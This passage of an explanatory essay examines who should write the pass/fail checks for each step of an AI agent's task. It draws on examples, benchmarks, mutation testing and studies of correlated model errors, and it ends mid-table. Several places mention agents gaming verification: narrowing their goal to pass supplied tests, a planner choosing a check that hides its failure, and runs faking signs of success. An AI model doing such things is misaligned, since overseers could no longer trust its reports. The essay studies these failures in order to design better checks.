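# Who writes the checks for an AI agent's steps: the user or the planner

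## How a step in an agent's task is tied to a check

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal. It takes an action, such as clicking on a web page, typing or running a command, and receives the result before it acts again. Many tasks take dozens of steps, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, failures are unrelated and any one of them ruins the task, the agent completes the task only about 36% of the time. Some developers therefore make their agents pass a check after each step, which is a condition that must hold before the step counts as done.

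A check can catch a failed click before the agent takes further steps that depend on it. The check also defines success for that step, so it matters who writes it. The user can write it, or a developer can on the user's behalf. The part of the system that chose the step can also write it, in which case the agent works to its own standard.

### Three roles in one shopping task

To buy something on Amazon, an agent must search for the product, open the first result, add it to the cart and go to checkout. In January 2026, the developer of Predicate, a software layer that verifies what agents do in a web browser, presented this task on the discussion site Hacker News (tonyww, 2026). The developer divided the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

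The planner breaks the task into steps. In this system it was DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, and for each step it produced both an intention and a statement of what must be true afterwards. The executor carries out the step. Here a much smaller model, a Qwen with about three billion parameters, picked the concrete action, such as a click on one numbered element of the page. The verifier evaluates the check and returns pass or fail. A program did that job by looking up facts about the page: its address, whether some element exists, whether a side panel has opened. With conditions of that kind, the four steps might look like this:

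| Step from the planner | Action by the executor | Condition that must hold afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Type the product's name and submit it | The address has changed and product links exist |
| Open a product | Click the first result | The address is that of a product page |
| Add it to the cart | Click "Add to cart" | A cart panel has appeared |
| Go to checkout | Click the checkout button | The address contains "checkout" and a button exists |

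Web pages load slowly and unevenly, so the verifier retries a check that fails at first. In one of tonyww's examples, it looks for a search box every quarter of a second for up to ten seconds, taking a new snapshot each time because the page may have changed. If a required condition still does not hold, the step fails, and the run stops and leaves a record for debugging. Without the check, the agent would carry on as if it had reached the right page.

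### The condition after an action

Computer scientists call such a condition a post-condition, and its classic form comes from Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A Hoare triple, now usually written {P} Q {R}, means that if condition P holds before program Q starts, and Q finishes, then condition R holds at the end. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) uses the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list. P requires that the list is not empty, and R requires that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. R needs both requirements because a program that always returned the first element would meet the first, and one that returned some enormous number would meet the second. For the shopping agent, P could be that the product is in the cart, Q the click on the checkout button, and R that the checkout page is open. Under Hoare's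 rule of composition, when the R of one step is the P of the next, the two steps together lead from the first step's P to the second step's R, so a check after "add to cart" also confirms that the agent can proceed to checkout.

Michelson, Bibal and Minton built a framework for web agents on the same pattern. In *Agents on a LEASH* (2026), each small task has a "pre-sensing" part, an action and a "post-sensing" part. To log in, the agent finds the username field, types the name, then reads the field back to confirm that the value is correct.

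An agent's verifier tests a triple's condition, R, when the run reaches it. Hoare wanted to prove triples from the text of a program, for every input, but nobody can do that for a click on a live shop whose code the agent's developer has never seen. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) describes run-time testing as common to most programming languages: the program evaluates the assertion at that point and raises an error if it is false. A pass shows that R held this time, but neither a pass nor a proof shows that R was the right condition to check. Hoare thought the most important property of a program was whether it "accomplishes the intentions of its user", and his method starts after somebody has written those intentions as assertions. Under his rules of consequence, a program that guarantees R also guarantees everything R implies, so a triple can be valid even if its R requires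 very little.

### The user asserts, or the planner proposes

In the Hacker News thread, tonyww wrote that the link between a step and its check can come from "the user (explicit assertions)" or from "the planner/executor proposing a post-condition". The user writes the condition into the code or a settings file before the run, while in the planner's case a model produces it during the run, along with the step it is supposed to test.

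The thread also contains a check for the last step of the shopping task. Its core is a single line:

```
all_of(url_contains("checkout"), exists("role=button"))
```

The first part is true if the page's address includes the text "checkout". The second is true if the page has at least one element that functions as a button. `all_of` requires both, and the developer marked the whole check as required, so a failure ends the run. Elsewhere in the thread, tonyww described nearly the same condition in words as an example of what a planner might propose, but that version required a checkout button. The code accepts any button, and neither version checks what is in the cart.

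Such a line doesn't show whether a user typed it or a planner generated it, and the verifier would treat it the same either way. The documentation for *predicate-secure*, a later tool from the same company, PredicateSystems, includes a policy file in which a person sets the rule for clicks on checkout elements. That rule requires both an address containing "/checkout" and the element that lists the cart's items. These two examples don't establish a general difference between people and planners, but they show how much the choice of condition can vary even for such an ordinary step.

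One participant objected that writing the tests could take as long as scripting the actions, because the user would have to describe how every page should look after each action. The developer, tonyww, answered that the developers choose the checks for each step from a small generic set. In reply to a comparison with software testing, tonyww added that the conditions are "often proposed alongside the plan on the fly". Scripts fix their page elements and order of actions in advance, so they tend to break at an arbitrary line when a site's layout changes. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, and when it fails, it does so at a named condition.

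This answers about half of the objection. Ready-made parts make a check short to write, but somebody still has to decide whether the checkout step needs a condition on the address, the cart, or both, and that decision takes most of the thought. If the user makes it for every step, much of the work remains, though a condition on the outcome may well still hold after a redesign that breaks a script. If the planner makes it, the user has almost no work to do, but also states almost nothing about what each step is for.

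Some research systems have the planner write the checks. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents VeriMAP, whose planner splits a task into subtasks and writes "verification functions" for each of them in the same pass. A check can also belong to a tool instead of coming from the user or the planner. In *ToolGate* (2026), every tool has a contract made up of a precondition on the system's recorded state and a post-condition on that state and the tool's result. The same contract applies whichever plan calls the tool. It could establish that a payment returned a valid receipt, but it could not include a particular user's preferences, such as wanting the blue version of a product.

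### Four questions inside the word "independent"

A check's independence from the agent whose work it tests involves four separate questions: who writes the check, what the author saw before writing it, who evaluates it, and what evidence the evaluation uses. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Having a separate author write a check doesn't guarantee that the check is relevant to the step. Michelson and colleagues wrote the steps and checks for an agent that screens submissions to the *Journal of AI Research*. In one step, the agent assesses whether the submitters answered three required questions, and the check then confirms that a pop-up window existed and has closed. The agent faulted 16 submissions on this point and was wrong about 3, partly because the model judged the quality of the answers when it only had to confirm that they were present. The check could not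 have caught this error because it doesn't test the assessment.

The same author can have different information depending on when it writes a check. A planner that writes a post-condition alongside a step has its plan but not the result. If it has misread the task, the same misreading can affect both the step and the check. A model could also write the checks before it has any plan, and a person could write them while reading the agent's finished work. In March 2026 tonyww described a version of the company's tool in which a small local model generates the conditions from the changes that an action has just made to the page. Because that model works from the outcome, its conditions could easily describe what happened instead of what should have happened.

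Two research groups limit what the component that writes the checks can see. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report that when a single model call both wrote and applied the scoring criteria, the model tailored them to the agent's behaviour. They now generate the criteria from the task alone. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, give the component that sets the final acceptance criteria only the task and some data about the starting state. It has no tools and can't see the agent's record, answer or finished files. This is meant to stop an agent from narrowing its own goal, for instance to making the supplied tests pass.

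Someone who writes criteria without seeing the agent's attempt cannot foresee everything the agent will do. Rosset and colleagues therefore mark some criteria as conditional, such as buying non-organic blueberries only if organic ones are unavailable, and decide whether they apply after the attempt. They also check the finished attempt for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in the cart, and add criteria for those.

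The evaluator and the evidence are harder to separate, because changing one often changes the other. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a hard-coded program with a language model as judges of 120 agent runs. The program matched human verdicts on 113 tasks and the model on 95. However, the program read the exact state of the application, while the model worked from the agent's trace and from screenshots, which omitted details such as terminal output that had scrolled off the screen. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap came from the judge and how much from the evidence, so it does not by itself justify taking AI out of the verifier.

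Different conditions need different kinds of evidence. Sun and colleagues distinguish "record" evidence, which comes from the log of the agent's tool calls, from "world" evidence, which comes from the state the agent left behind. For the shopper, a logged click on "Add to cart" is record evidence and the contents of the cart are world evidence. In their system, a log entry can neither satisfy nor refute a condition about the world, and a final outcome supported only by log entries stays unverified. World evidence can also be insufficient. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested verifiers on 2,586 criteria with human judgments, 411 of which concerned how the agent had worked, such as whether it had consulted the required sources. Many such actions leave no mark on the final state. If the user had asked the shopper to compare three sellers first, the contents of the cart would not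 show whether it had done so.

Predicate uses a program to evaluate its checks; "the verifier itself is not an AI", tonyww wrote in the thread. The same predicate on the same snapshot always gives the same result, and a confident summary from the agent cannot change it. But the planner may still have written the check, with its own plan in view. The snapshots also leave out evidence. The system prunes roughly 95% of a page's elements from them, and the executor picks its clicks from the same kind of snapshot, so an element lost in the pruning can be missing for both the executor and the verifier. Predicate's documentation also warns that the browser's permission prompts can be invisible to snapshots.

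Sun and colleagues' system is stricter but has the same limit. Only a fixed program can award a pass, but language models still interpret the task, choose the procedures and review the evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement can produce an incorrect certificate even when the program combines the results correctly.

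## What makes a check weak, and how weakness is measured

Logicians rank conditions by implication. Condition A is stronger than condition B if every state that satisfies A also satisfies B, but some states satisfy B and not A. "The cart holds one blue kettle" is stronger than "the cart holds a kettle", because every cart that meets the first condition also meets the second, while a cart with a red kettle meets only the second. Adding a requirement to a check with "and" either strengthens the check or leaves it as it was. The weakest condition is "true", which every state satisfies, so a step with that check passes whatever the agent does. Formal specifications can be weak in the same way. A specification for the largest number in a list must require that the result is in the list and that no number in the list is larger, and dropping either requirement would let some wrong results pass.

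Implication can't rank many pairs of conditions. Neither "the address contains 'checkout'" nor "the cart holds one kettle" implies the other, because a shopper can reach the checkout with a toaster or put a kettle in the cart and go on browsing. Implication also doesn't account for what the user would call a failure. A weak check accepts such outcomes, and it can do so even if it is much stronger than some other check.

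### False acceptance and false rejection

A check can go wrong by accepting a wrong outcome or rejecting a right one. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write checks for 222 tasks and counted these two errors separately. They also counted crashes and timeouts separately, since those checks gave no verdict. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outcomes that are accepted. It differs from the share of accepted outcomes that are wrong, which also depends on how often the agent being checked makes mistakes.

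Strengthening a check makes it accept fewer states, which can reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections, but never the reverse. Whether the author trades one for the other depends on which states the check newly rejects. If they are all wrong outcomes, false rejections don't increase.

Some checks both reject correct runs and accept incorrect ones, and making them stricter cannot fix them. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must assign a record called Plot B3 to a person and leave the record's status alone. One model-written check required the status to be "Active", which it was when the model wrote the check. When the same task started with the status "Dormant", the check rejected a run that correctly left it alone and accepted one that wrongly changed it to "Active". Another check for the same task compared the status before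 and after the run, and it judged every test outcome correctly in both cases. Whether the status changed depends on both the starting and final states, so a check that looks only at the final state cannot test for it.

Ning and colleagues looked for this kind of error across 48 groups of tasks. They replayed a solution that had been right until the starting data changed, and 11 of 192 model-written checks still accepted it.

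### The checkout step again

The check that tonyww posted for the last step of the shopping task passes if the address contains "checkout" and the page has a button. Suppose the user asked for one blue kettle, priced at $40. The user could also require that the page list only the blue kettle, with a quantity of one. A more cautious user could add that the total must be exactly $40.

| Page after the click | Acceptable to the user? | Address and button | Item and quantity added | Exact total added |
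|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue kettle, $40 | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| A toaster | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Two blue kettles | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| An error page with a "Try again" button | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| A sign-in page whose address mentions checkout | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| One blue kettle, $36 after a discount | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The sign-in page is a realistic case because a shop may send logged-out customers to an address such as `/signin?return=/checkout`, which contains the word the check looks for.

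Adding the item and quantity removes all four false acceptances without creating any false rejections. Adding the exact total removes none of the errors in the table and creates a false rejection, because the user would welcome the discount. A total of at most $40 would accept the discount and still reject an unexpected charge. The exact total fails because it records what the user expected to see rather than what the user wanted, which was to pay no more than $40. A planner could also have written the condition on item and quantity, since both are in the request.

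Checks that AI agents write can be too strict for equally mundane reasons. In one retail task that Yin and colleagues examined, a generated check used a list of keywords to identify three office products. The list left out headphones, so the check found only two of the products and rejected all nine valid solutions.

### How a weak check compounds over ten steps

A single false acceptance may look harmless, but an agent that passes ten checks in a row relies on all ten. Let *p* be the chance that a step is right, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a step is right, given that it passed, is:

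```
P(right | pass) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]
```

The chance that a step is right, given that it passed, is a fraction. The numerator is the chance that the step is right and passes. The denominator adds the chance that it is wrong and passes. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right, given that all ten passed, is this fraction to the tenth power.

Suppose steps are right 90% of the time and the checks reject 5% of right steps. With a false acceptance rate of 50%, a step that passes is right with probability 0.855 / 0.905, or about 94.5%, and a run of ten passing steps is fully right only about 57% of the time. With a false acceptance rate of 5%, those probabilities are 99.4% and about 94%. Without checks, the agent would get all ten steps right about 35% of the time.

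| False acceptance | False rejection | Runs that pass all ten checks | Share of those that are fully right | Fully right runs that a check stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 37% | 57% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 94% | 40% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 93% | 89% |

The agent is equally capable in the first two rows, and in both about 21% of all runs finish with every step right. The better check cuts the runs that finish with a hidden mistake from about 16% to about 1%. In the last row, passing runs are almost as trustworthy as before, but the checks now stop nearly nine in ten of the runs that made no mistake. A developer who looks only at the runs that pass will not notice that the checks are too strict.

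If the agent could undo each failed step and try again with the same odds, every run would eventually finish, and 57% and 94% would be the overall success rates. A false rejection would then only require another attempt. The agent can remove a product from a cart, but it can't take back an email it has sent.

These rates are invented, and measured rates vary widely with the model and the kind of task. Assuming that steps fail independently is also generous, because an agent that misreads the request may get several steps wrong together.

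### Doing nothing, or leaving out the step that matters

Nobody can list every state a live shop could be in, so developers test a check on outcomes whose correct verdict they already know. The easiest one to use is the state before the step. If the step is supposed to change something, the check must fail on that state, or the agent could pass by doing nothing.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, made this a rule of the pipeline that generates tasks and checks for training a tool-using model. For a task that must change something, the pipeline first evaluates each target predicate on the initial state and regenerates or revises any that is already true. Otherwise a run that changed nothing could enter the training data as a success.

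The rule applies to targets. A condition such as "the other products in the cart are unchanged" holds at the start by definition, but it still belongs in a check as long as another part of the check fails at the start. In tonyww's check, the address is the part that fails. The second part adds very little because the cart page already has a button before the click.

In some tasks, the right outcome leaves the recorded state unchanged, for example when an agent should refuse a request. *Veritas* (2026) reports tests of the official checks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. For 23 of those, the check doesn't require any particular information in the agent's messages either, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The check would have to examine what the agent told the customer, because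 a stricter condition on the database would not help.

A second test leaves out the step that matters and keeps the rest. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, used an AI agent to write 105 command-line tasks, most with six segments. For each segment, the agent did the work in a real software environment, then wrote a reference solution and the checks. Each segment has at least one "key step", where the usual approach goes wrong in that environment. One task is to pack installed software into an archive that works elsewhere. A plain archive unpacks without error, but the software still refers to its old location unless the agent solving the task makes those paths relative. A check that only unpacked the archive would miss the problem.

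Huang and colleagues told the agent to write checks that meet two conditions:

```
V(state before the segment) = 0
V(state after the solution without its key step) = 0
```

Here *V* is 1 if all the segment's checks pass and 0 if at least one fails. The pipeline accepted a task if the reference solution passed every segment in a fresh environment. It did not enforce either condition, but Huang and colleagues measured afterwards how often the accepted tasks met them. The checks failed on the state before the segment in 601 of 602 segments (99.8%), and without the key step in 598 of 604 (99.0%). Check scripts that crashed did not count as failures, so they did not inflate these numbers.

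The results are very good for conditions that the agent was only instructed to follow. However, the same agent picked the key step and wrote the check with it in mind, so the second figure covers an omission that the agent expected. The checks did somewhat worse when the replay skipped the entire previous segment, correctly failing in 462 of 501 cases (92.2%). Huang and colleagues also removed a key step and then ran the next segment as usual. The next segment's checks failed in 421 of 500 cases (84.2%), so they missed the omission about one time in six. An agent's developer therefore can't count on a later check to catch what an earlier one missed.

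Tonyww's checkout condition would do well on these tests. It fails on the cart page before the click and fails if the agent never clicks, and it passes when the right kettle reaches the checkout. But it also passes when the toaster gets there instead. Both tests use cases where the agent plainly hasn't done the step, while many real mistakes look much more like success.

### Damaging a solution that works

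Mutation testing, which dates to work by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward in 1978, measures how well tests catch faults put into a program on purpose. A tester makes many faulty variants of the program and runs the tests on each. The mutation score is the share of variants the tests catch, and each variant they miss points to something they don't cover. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) applies the method to the software around agents and recommends it for finding out whether tests reliably catch known kinds of failure, though searching for unknown kinds requires other methods.

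To test an agent's check, the tester damages the run or its outcome, for instance by swapping the kettle for a toaster or changing the quantity to two. *Veritas* includes such near misses among its tests of τ²-bench. The official checks handled every test correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, they rejected an agent that did nothing, but they also accepted at least one near miss, so testing them only on the starting state would not have revealed the weakness.

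Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, automated the damage for long tasks that span several desktop applications. Their program swaps names, shifts dates by a day or a week, scales amounts or leaves out fees. It then reruns the task with the wrong value in place and computes a rejection rate:

```
R = mutations caught / mutations that ran
```

They kept a task if R was at least 0.5, a lenient standard that lets up to half of the mutations go uncaught. R also overstates how many mutations the checks catch, because a mutation counts as caught if the outcome differs from the reference outcome, even when every check passed.

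A mutation score also depends on which mutations the tester tries. Tonyww's condition catches none of the four wrong outcomes in the table above. If the tester adds a search page, a product page, the cart page and a blank page, the condition catches those four and scores 4 out of 8. It would then meet a threshold of one half, even though it would still miss the original four.

Hu and colleagues found that many of the checks a language model had extracted from existing tasks tested only whether a run was internally consistent. Suppose an agent must add up a customer's charges and write the total in a memo. A check that compares the memo with the charges the agent collected will pass even if the agent invented the charges. Hu and colleagues therefore replace the run's intermediate values in the check with the correct ones from a reference run. For the shopper, "the total equals the sum of the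 prices" has the same weakness, because it is true of any correctly totaled cart, whatever the cart contains.

### Solutions that must pass

A check that always fails would catch every mutation, so a tester also needs to try it on correct outcomes. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* pairs each damaged record of a run with an intact control. In one kind of pair, the damaged record lacks a successful tool call that the control contains. The test measures how many faults a verifier detects and how often it raises a false alarm. A verifier that declines to answer gets no credit on either measure.

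A check should accept the reference solution, but that alone is not enough. Yin and colleagues require their test cases to expose three kinds of useless check. Wrong solutions expose a check that always passes, and right solutions expose one that always fails. To expose a check that accepts only an exact copy of the reference solution, they include valid variants, such as solutions that order the actions differently or write the same value another way. Of their 4,993 test cases, 222 are reference solutions, 1,344 are valid variants, and the rest are wrong solutions. Of the wrong solutions, 798 are deliberate attacks, such as solutions that fake a sign of success.

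They also use mutation testing to find gaps in the test cases. They damage a trusted check, for example by deleting one of its requirements, and at least one test case must then get a different verdict. If deleting the quantity condition from the kettle check changed no verdicts, the test cases would evidently include no cart with the wrong quantity. The final test cases detected all 1,410 such changes.

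Even a good set of test cases is finite and can miss a flaw in a check. One check in Ning and colleagues' study judged all twelve of its main test outcomes correctly, then accepted an outcome that lacked one of nine required files. The check had read the file but looked for the relevant field in the wrong place.

Test results were nevertheless closely related to how the checks performed in use. Ning and colleagues let model-written checks decide when an agent's work was ready to deliver, starting from two saved points in each of 44 runs. The agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of the 33 runs where the assigned check had made no errors on the test outcomes, but in only 1 of the 11 where it had made at least one. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since a confusing task could lead to both a bad check and bad work.

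## Arguments for a separate author of the checks

The argument against letting the planner write the checks is that they tend to miss its own mistakes. A separate author can also write weak checks, so the argument rests only on this tendency, which can arise in three ways.

### Three routes to a weak check

Suppose the user asks for "the kettle we had before, in blue". The planner takes this to mean the last kettle the user looked at, but the user meant the last one they bought. It therefore plans to buy the wrong model and writes a check that the cart holds exactly one blue kettle of that model. The check rejects toasters, red kettles and pairs of kettles, so it would do well on many of the tests described above. It still accepts the wrong kettle, because the same misreading produced both the plan and the check. This can happen without bad intent, and more effort would not prevent it, because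 the planner would only test more precisely for the wrong kettle.

An author may also check whatever is easiest to observe, even without bad intent. A planner that understands the request perfectly may still check the page's address rather than whether a kettle is suitable, because the address takes only one line of code to check. The plan makes this more likely, since it already lists visible events such as a new page or a cart panel. But a separate author who works from the same snapshots sees the same easy facts, and some of the official τ²-bench checks that *Veritas* tested look only at the database. Better evidence would probably reduce this problem more than a separate author would.

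Finally, a planner that writes its own checks may gain when its work passes them. A contractor who writes the inspection list and gets paid when the work passes has a reason to keep the list short. For a planner, the gain would come from training or selection. If a developer trains a planner on the runs that passed its own checks, the training reinforces whatever made those runs pass, including easy checks. A developer who keeps whichever of two planners has the higher pass rate creates the same pressure. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, though a planner that did aim to hide a failure could choose a check that misses it. A separate author removes this incentive only if it doesn't also gain from passes.

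### One hundred runs, two authors

In an invented example, an agent does 100 tasks. It gets 80 right, misreads the request in 10, and understands the request in the other 10 but makes a slip, such as clicking on the wrong product. The planner's check catches 9 of the 10 slips, because the planner knew what should have happened, but it catches none of the misreadings, because the check is based on the same misreading.

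A second author, who has not seen the plan, writes a check that also catches 9 slips. Of the 10 tasks the planner misreads, this author misreads 3 in the same way, and its check catches the other 7.

| Check | Right runs accepted | Misread runs accepted | Slips accepted | Share of accepted runs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| The planner's | 80 | 10 | 1 | 80 of 91 (88%) |
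| The second author's | 80 | 3 | 1 | 80 of 84 (95%) |

The planner's check accepts 11 of the 20 wrong outcomes, a false acceptance rate of 55%. The second author's rate is 20%. If the second author shared none of the planner's misreadings, 80 of 81 accepted runs would be right (99%), and if it shared all ten, changing the author would make no difference.

The example favors the second author by assuming that it never misreads a task the planner read correctly. If it misread seven of those 90 tasks, its check would reject about six right runs, leaving 74 right among 78 accepted. The accepted runs would still be 95% right, but the user would lose six good results. Both calculations depend heavily on how many misreadings the two authors share, and I have simply assumed three.

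### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming. Several people write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's output. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

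Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read radar points, evaluated fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that they would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the trusted version's.

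The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If *p*ᵢ is the failure rate of program *i*, independence gives these probabilities for a single input:

```
P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) ... (1 − p27)                no program fails
P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + ... + p27/(1 − p27)]      exactly one fails
P(two or more fail) = 1 − P0 − P1
```

If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence.

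Individual pairs of programs show how this could affect a check. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Of two programs from Irvine, program 20 failed on all of those inputs and program 24 failed on none. Program 24 would therefore have caught every failure of program 8, while program 20 might have caught very few. Knight and Leveson counted two programs as failing together even when their wrong outputs differed, and comparing outputs would reveal some of those failures.

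About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with an angle of either zero or 180 degrees at the chosen point. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

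The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers were students with little work experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracies. The study's original conclusion was only that separate versions may still improve reliability, but by less than predicted by a calculation that assumes they fail independently.

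### Models that make the same mistakes

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

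Changing the coding tool helped only a little. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%). One mistake recurred across tools and languages. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because a smaller one can cover all three points without passing through all of them.

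Ron and colleagues also let the programs vote in groups of three, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. But voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times. Similarly, a second author of checks should help a lot with mistakes only one author makes, but not with mistakes both make.

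Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared errors on a much larger scale. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33% and 13%. Some of the excess is expected because question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models that agreed on the right answer appear to share an error.

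After accounting for the other factors measured, models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Buying the check from another vendor therefore provides only weak separation, which may weaken further as models improve.

These figures suggest that the example's three shared misreadings are plausible but perhaps optimistic. A second author would share three of the planner's ten misreadings if it misread five of the same tasks and made the planner's mistake in 60% of those five. If it misread all ten, it would share six, and 80 of 87 accepted runs (92%) would be right. This is a rough guide at best, because multiple-choice questions are a poor stand-in for a shopping request.

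Shared errors can also look like favoritism. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, which inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the grading model. The grading model gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it had made the same choice, so the inflation didn't require it to recognize or prefer the other model's writing.

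In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models judged finished answers directly. The study covered 37 models and nine kinds of task, from Sudoku to science questions, and measured "verifier gain":

```
gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right
```

In the 100-run example, the planner's check gains 8 percentage points and the second author's gains 15. Lu and colleagues found the same ordering, with models gaining least from judging their own answers and usually most from judging those of another model family. The more closely two models' solutions resembled each other, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Models that were better at solving the tasks also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

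A preference for familiar reasoning would explain this, but so would earlier self-checking. Two of the stronger families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, already checked their work while solving, using phrases like "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their outputs. The remaining errors were the ones they had missed, so checking again found little. Under either explanation, a different model is the better judge. However, the study did not have models write conditions before an attempt, so it supports a separate evaluator more directly than a separate author.

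### Older ways to separate the roles

Engineers have long tried to keep the people who check a system apart from those who build it. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the checkers took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, which helps them catch the developers' misreadings. Managerial independence lets them decide what to examine and how, so the developers cannot steer them toward the easy parts. Financial independence puts their budget outside the developers' control, which weakens the incentive to pass bad work. A second model that works from the planner's summary of the task would lack technical independence because it would inherit the planner's reading of the task.

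In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, the receiver of a program sets a safety policy, for instance that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier, who may be careless or malicious, must send a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The receiver's software works out from the program and the policy exactly what needs proving, and a small checker tests the proof. The checker rejects faulty proofs, as well as valid proofs of some easier claim, because they don't match the statement the receiver requires.

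The producer has most of the work to do under this arrangement, but no say in the standard. A user could similarly set the requirement "one blue kettle, at most $40" before the run and leave the planner to supply evidence that the cart meets it. Nobody can prove much about a live shop, so the evidence would have to be a record of the cart. The method also protects the receiver only against what the policy rules out, so a program can obey every rule about memory and still be useless.

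NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a separate checker for Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched in 1998 that could plan its own activities. The planner was a conventional program that searched for a schedule satisfying a list of constraints. Feather and Smith describe in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* how they loaded each finished plan into a database and checked it with queries. In software engineering, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's result is right.

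The oracles got their rules from the planner. A translator automatically turned each of the planner's more than 200 timing constraints into a database query, and the planner's experts ran it again when they changed the constraints. The oracles could therefore detect plans that broke the planner's constraints, but not constraints that were wrong from the start. If the constraints had allowed the engine to restart too soon, the planner would have scheduled an early restart and the plan would have passed the oracle's check.

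Smith, who worked on the planner, partly closed this gap. The planner's language was so limited that its experts sometimes had to split one simple requirement into several constraints, and could make mistakes in doing so. The database language was more flexible, so Smith could often write the original requirement by hand as a single query. That query tested whether the constraints together achieved what the experts had wanted. Writing it depended on going back to the requirement, which Smith could do without being an outsider.

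The checker also reported when a plan satisfied a rule trivially. For example, any plan with no thrust satisfies the rule "Every period of thrust must be followed by an idle period", so a pass on such a plan doesn't show how the planner handles thrust.

### The case for external verifiers, and what happened next

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) made an influential case for having something other than the language model verify its plans. It argued that language models could suggest plans but could neither plan reliably nor verify plans by themselves. In the paper's design, a model proposes a plan and a set of external critics examines it. If a critic objects, the model tries again. The critics that check correctness must be sound, which means that they never accept a plan that breaks their rules. With such a critic,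 GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds.

Some of their evidence came from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). The study compared GPT-4's first answers to 100 problems of each of four kinds with its answers under two repeated procedures. In one, GPT-4 judged its own answers and tried again after a rejection. In the other, a program judged the answers and told GPT-4 only whether they were right. The study also measured GPT-4's errors as a judge.

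| Problem | First answer right | Right after judging itself | Right with a program as judge | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Color a graph | 16% | 2% | 38% | 7% | 96% |
| Stack blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
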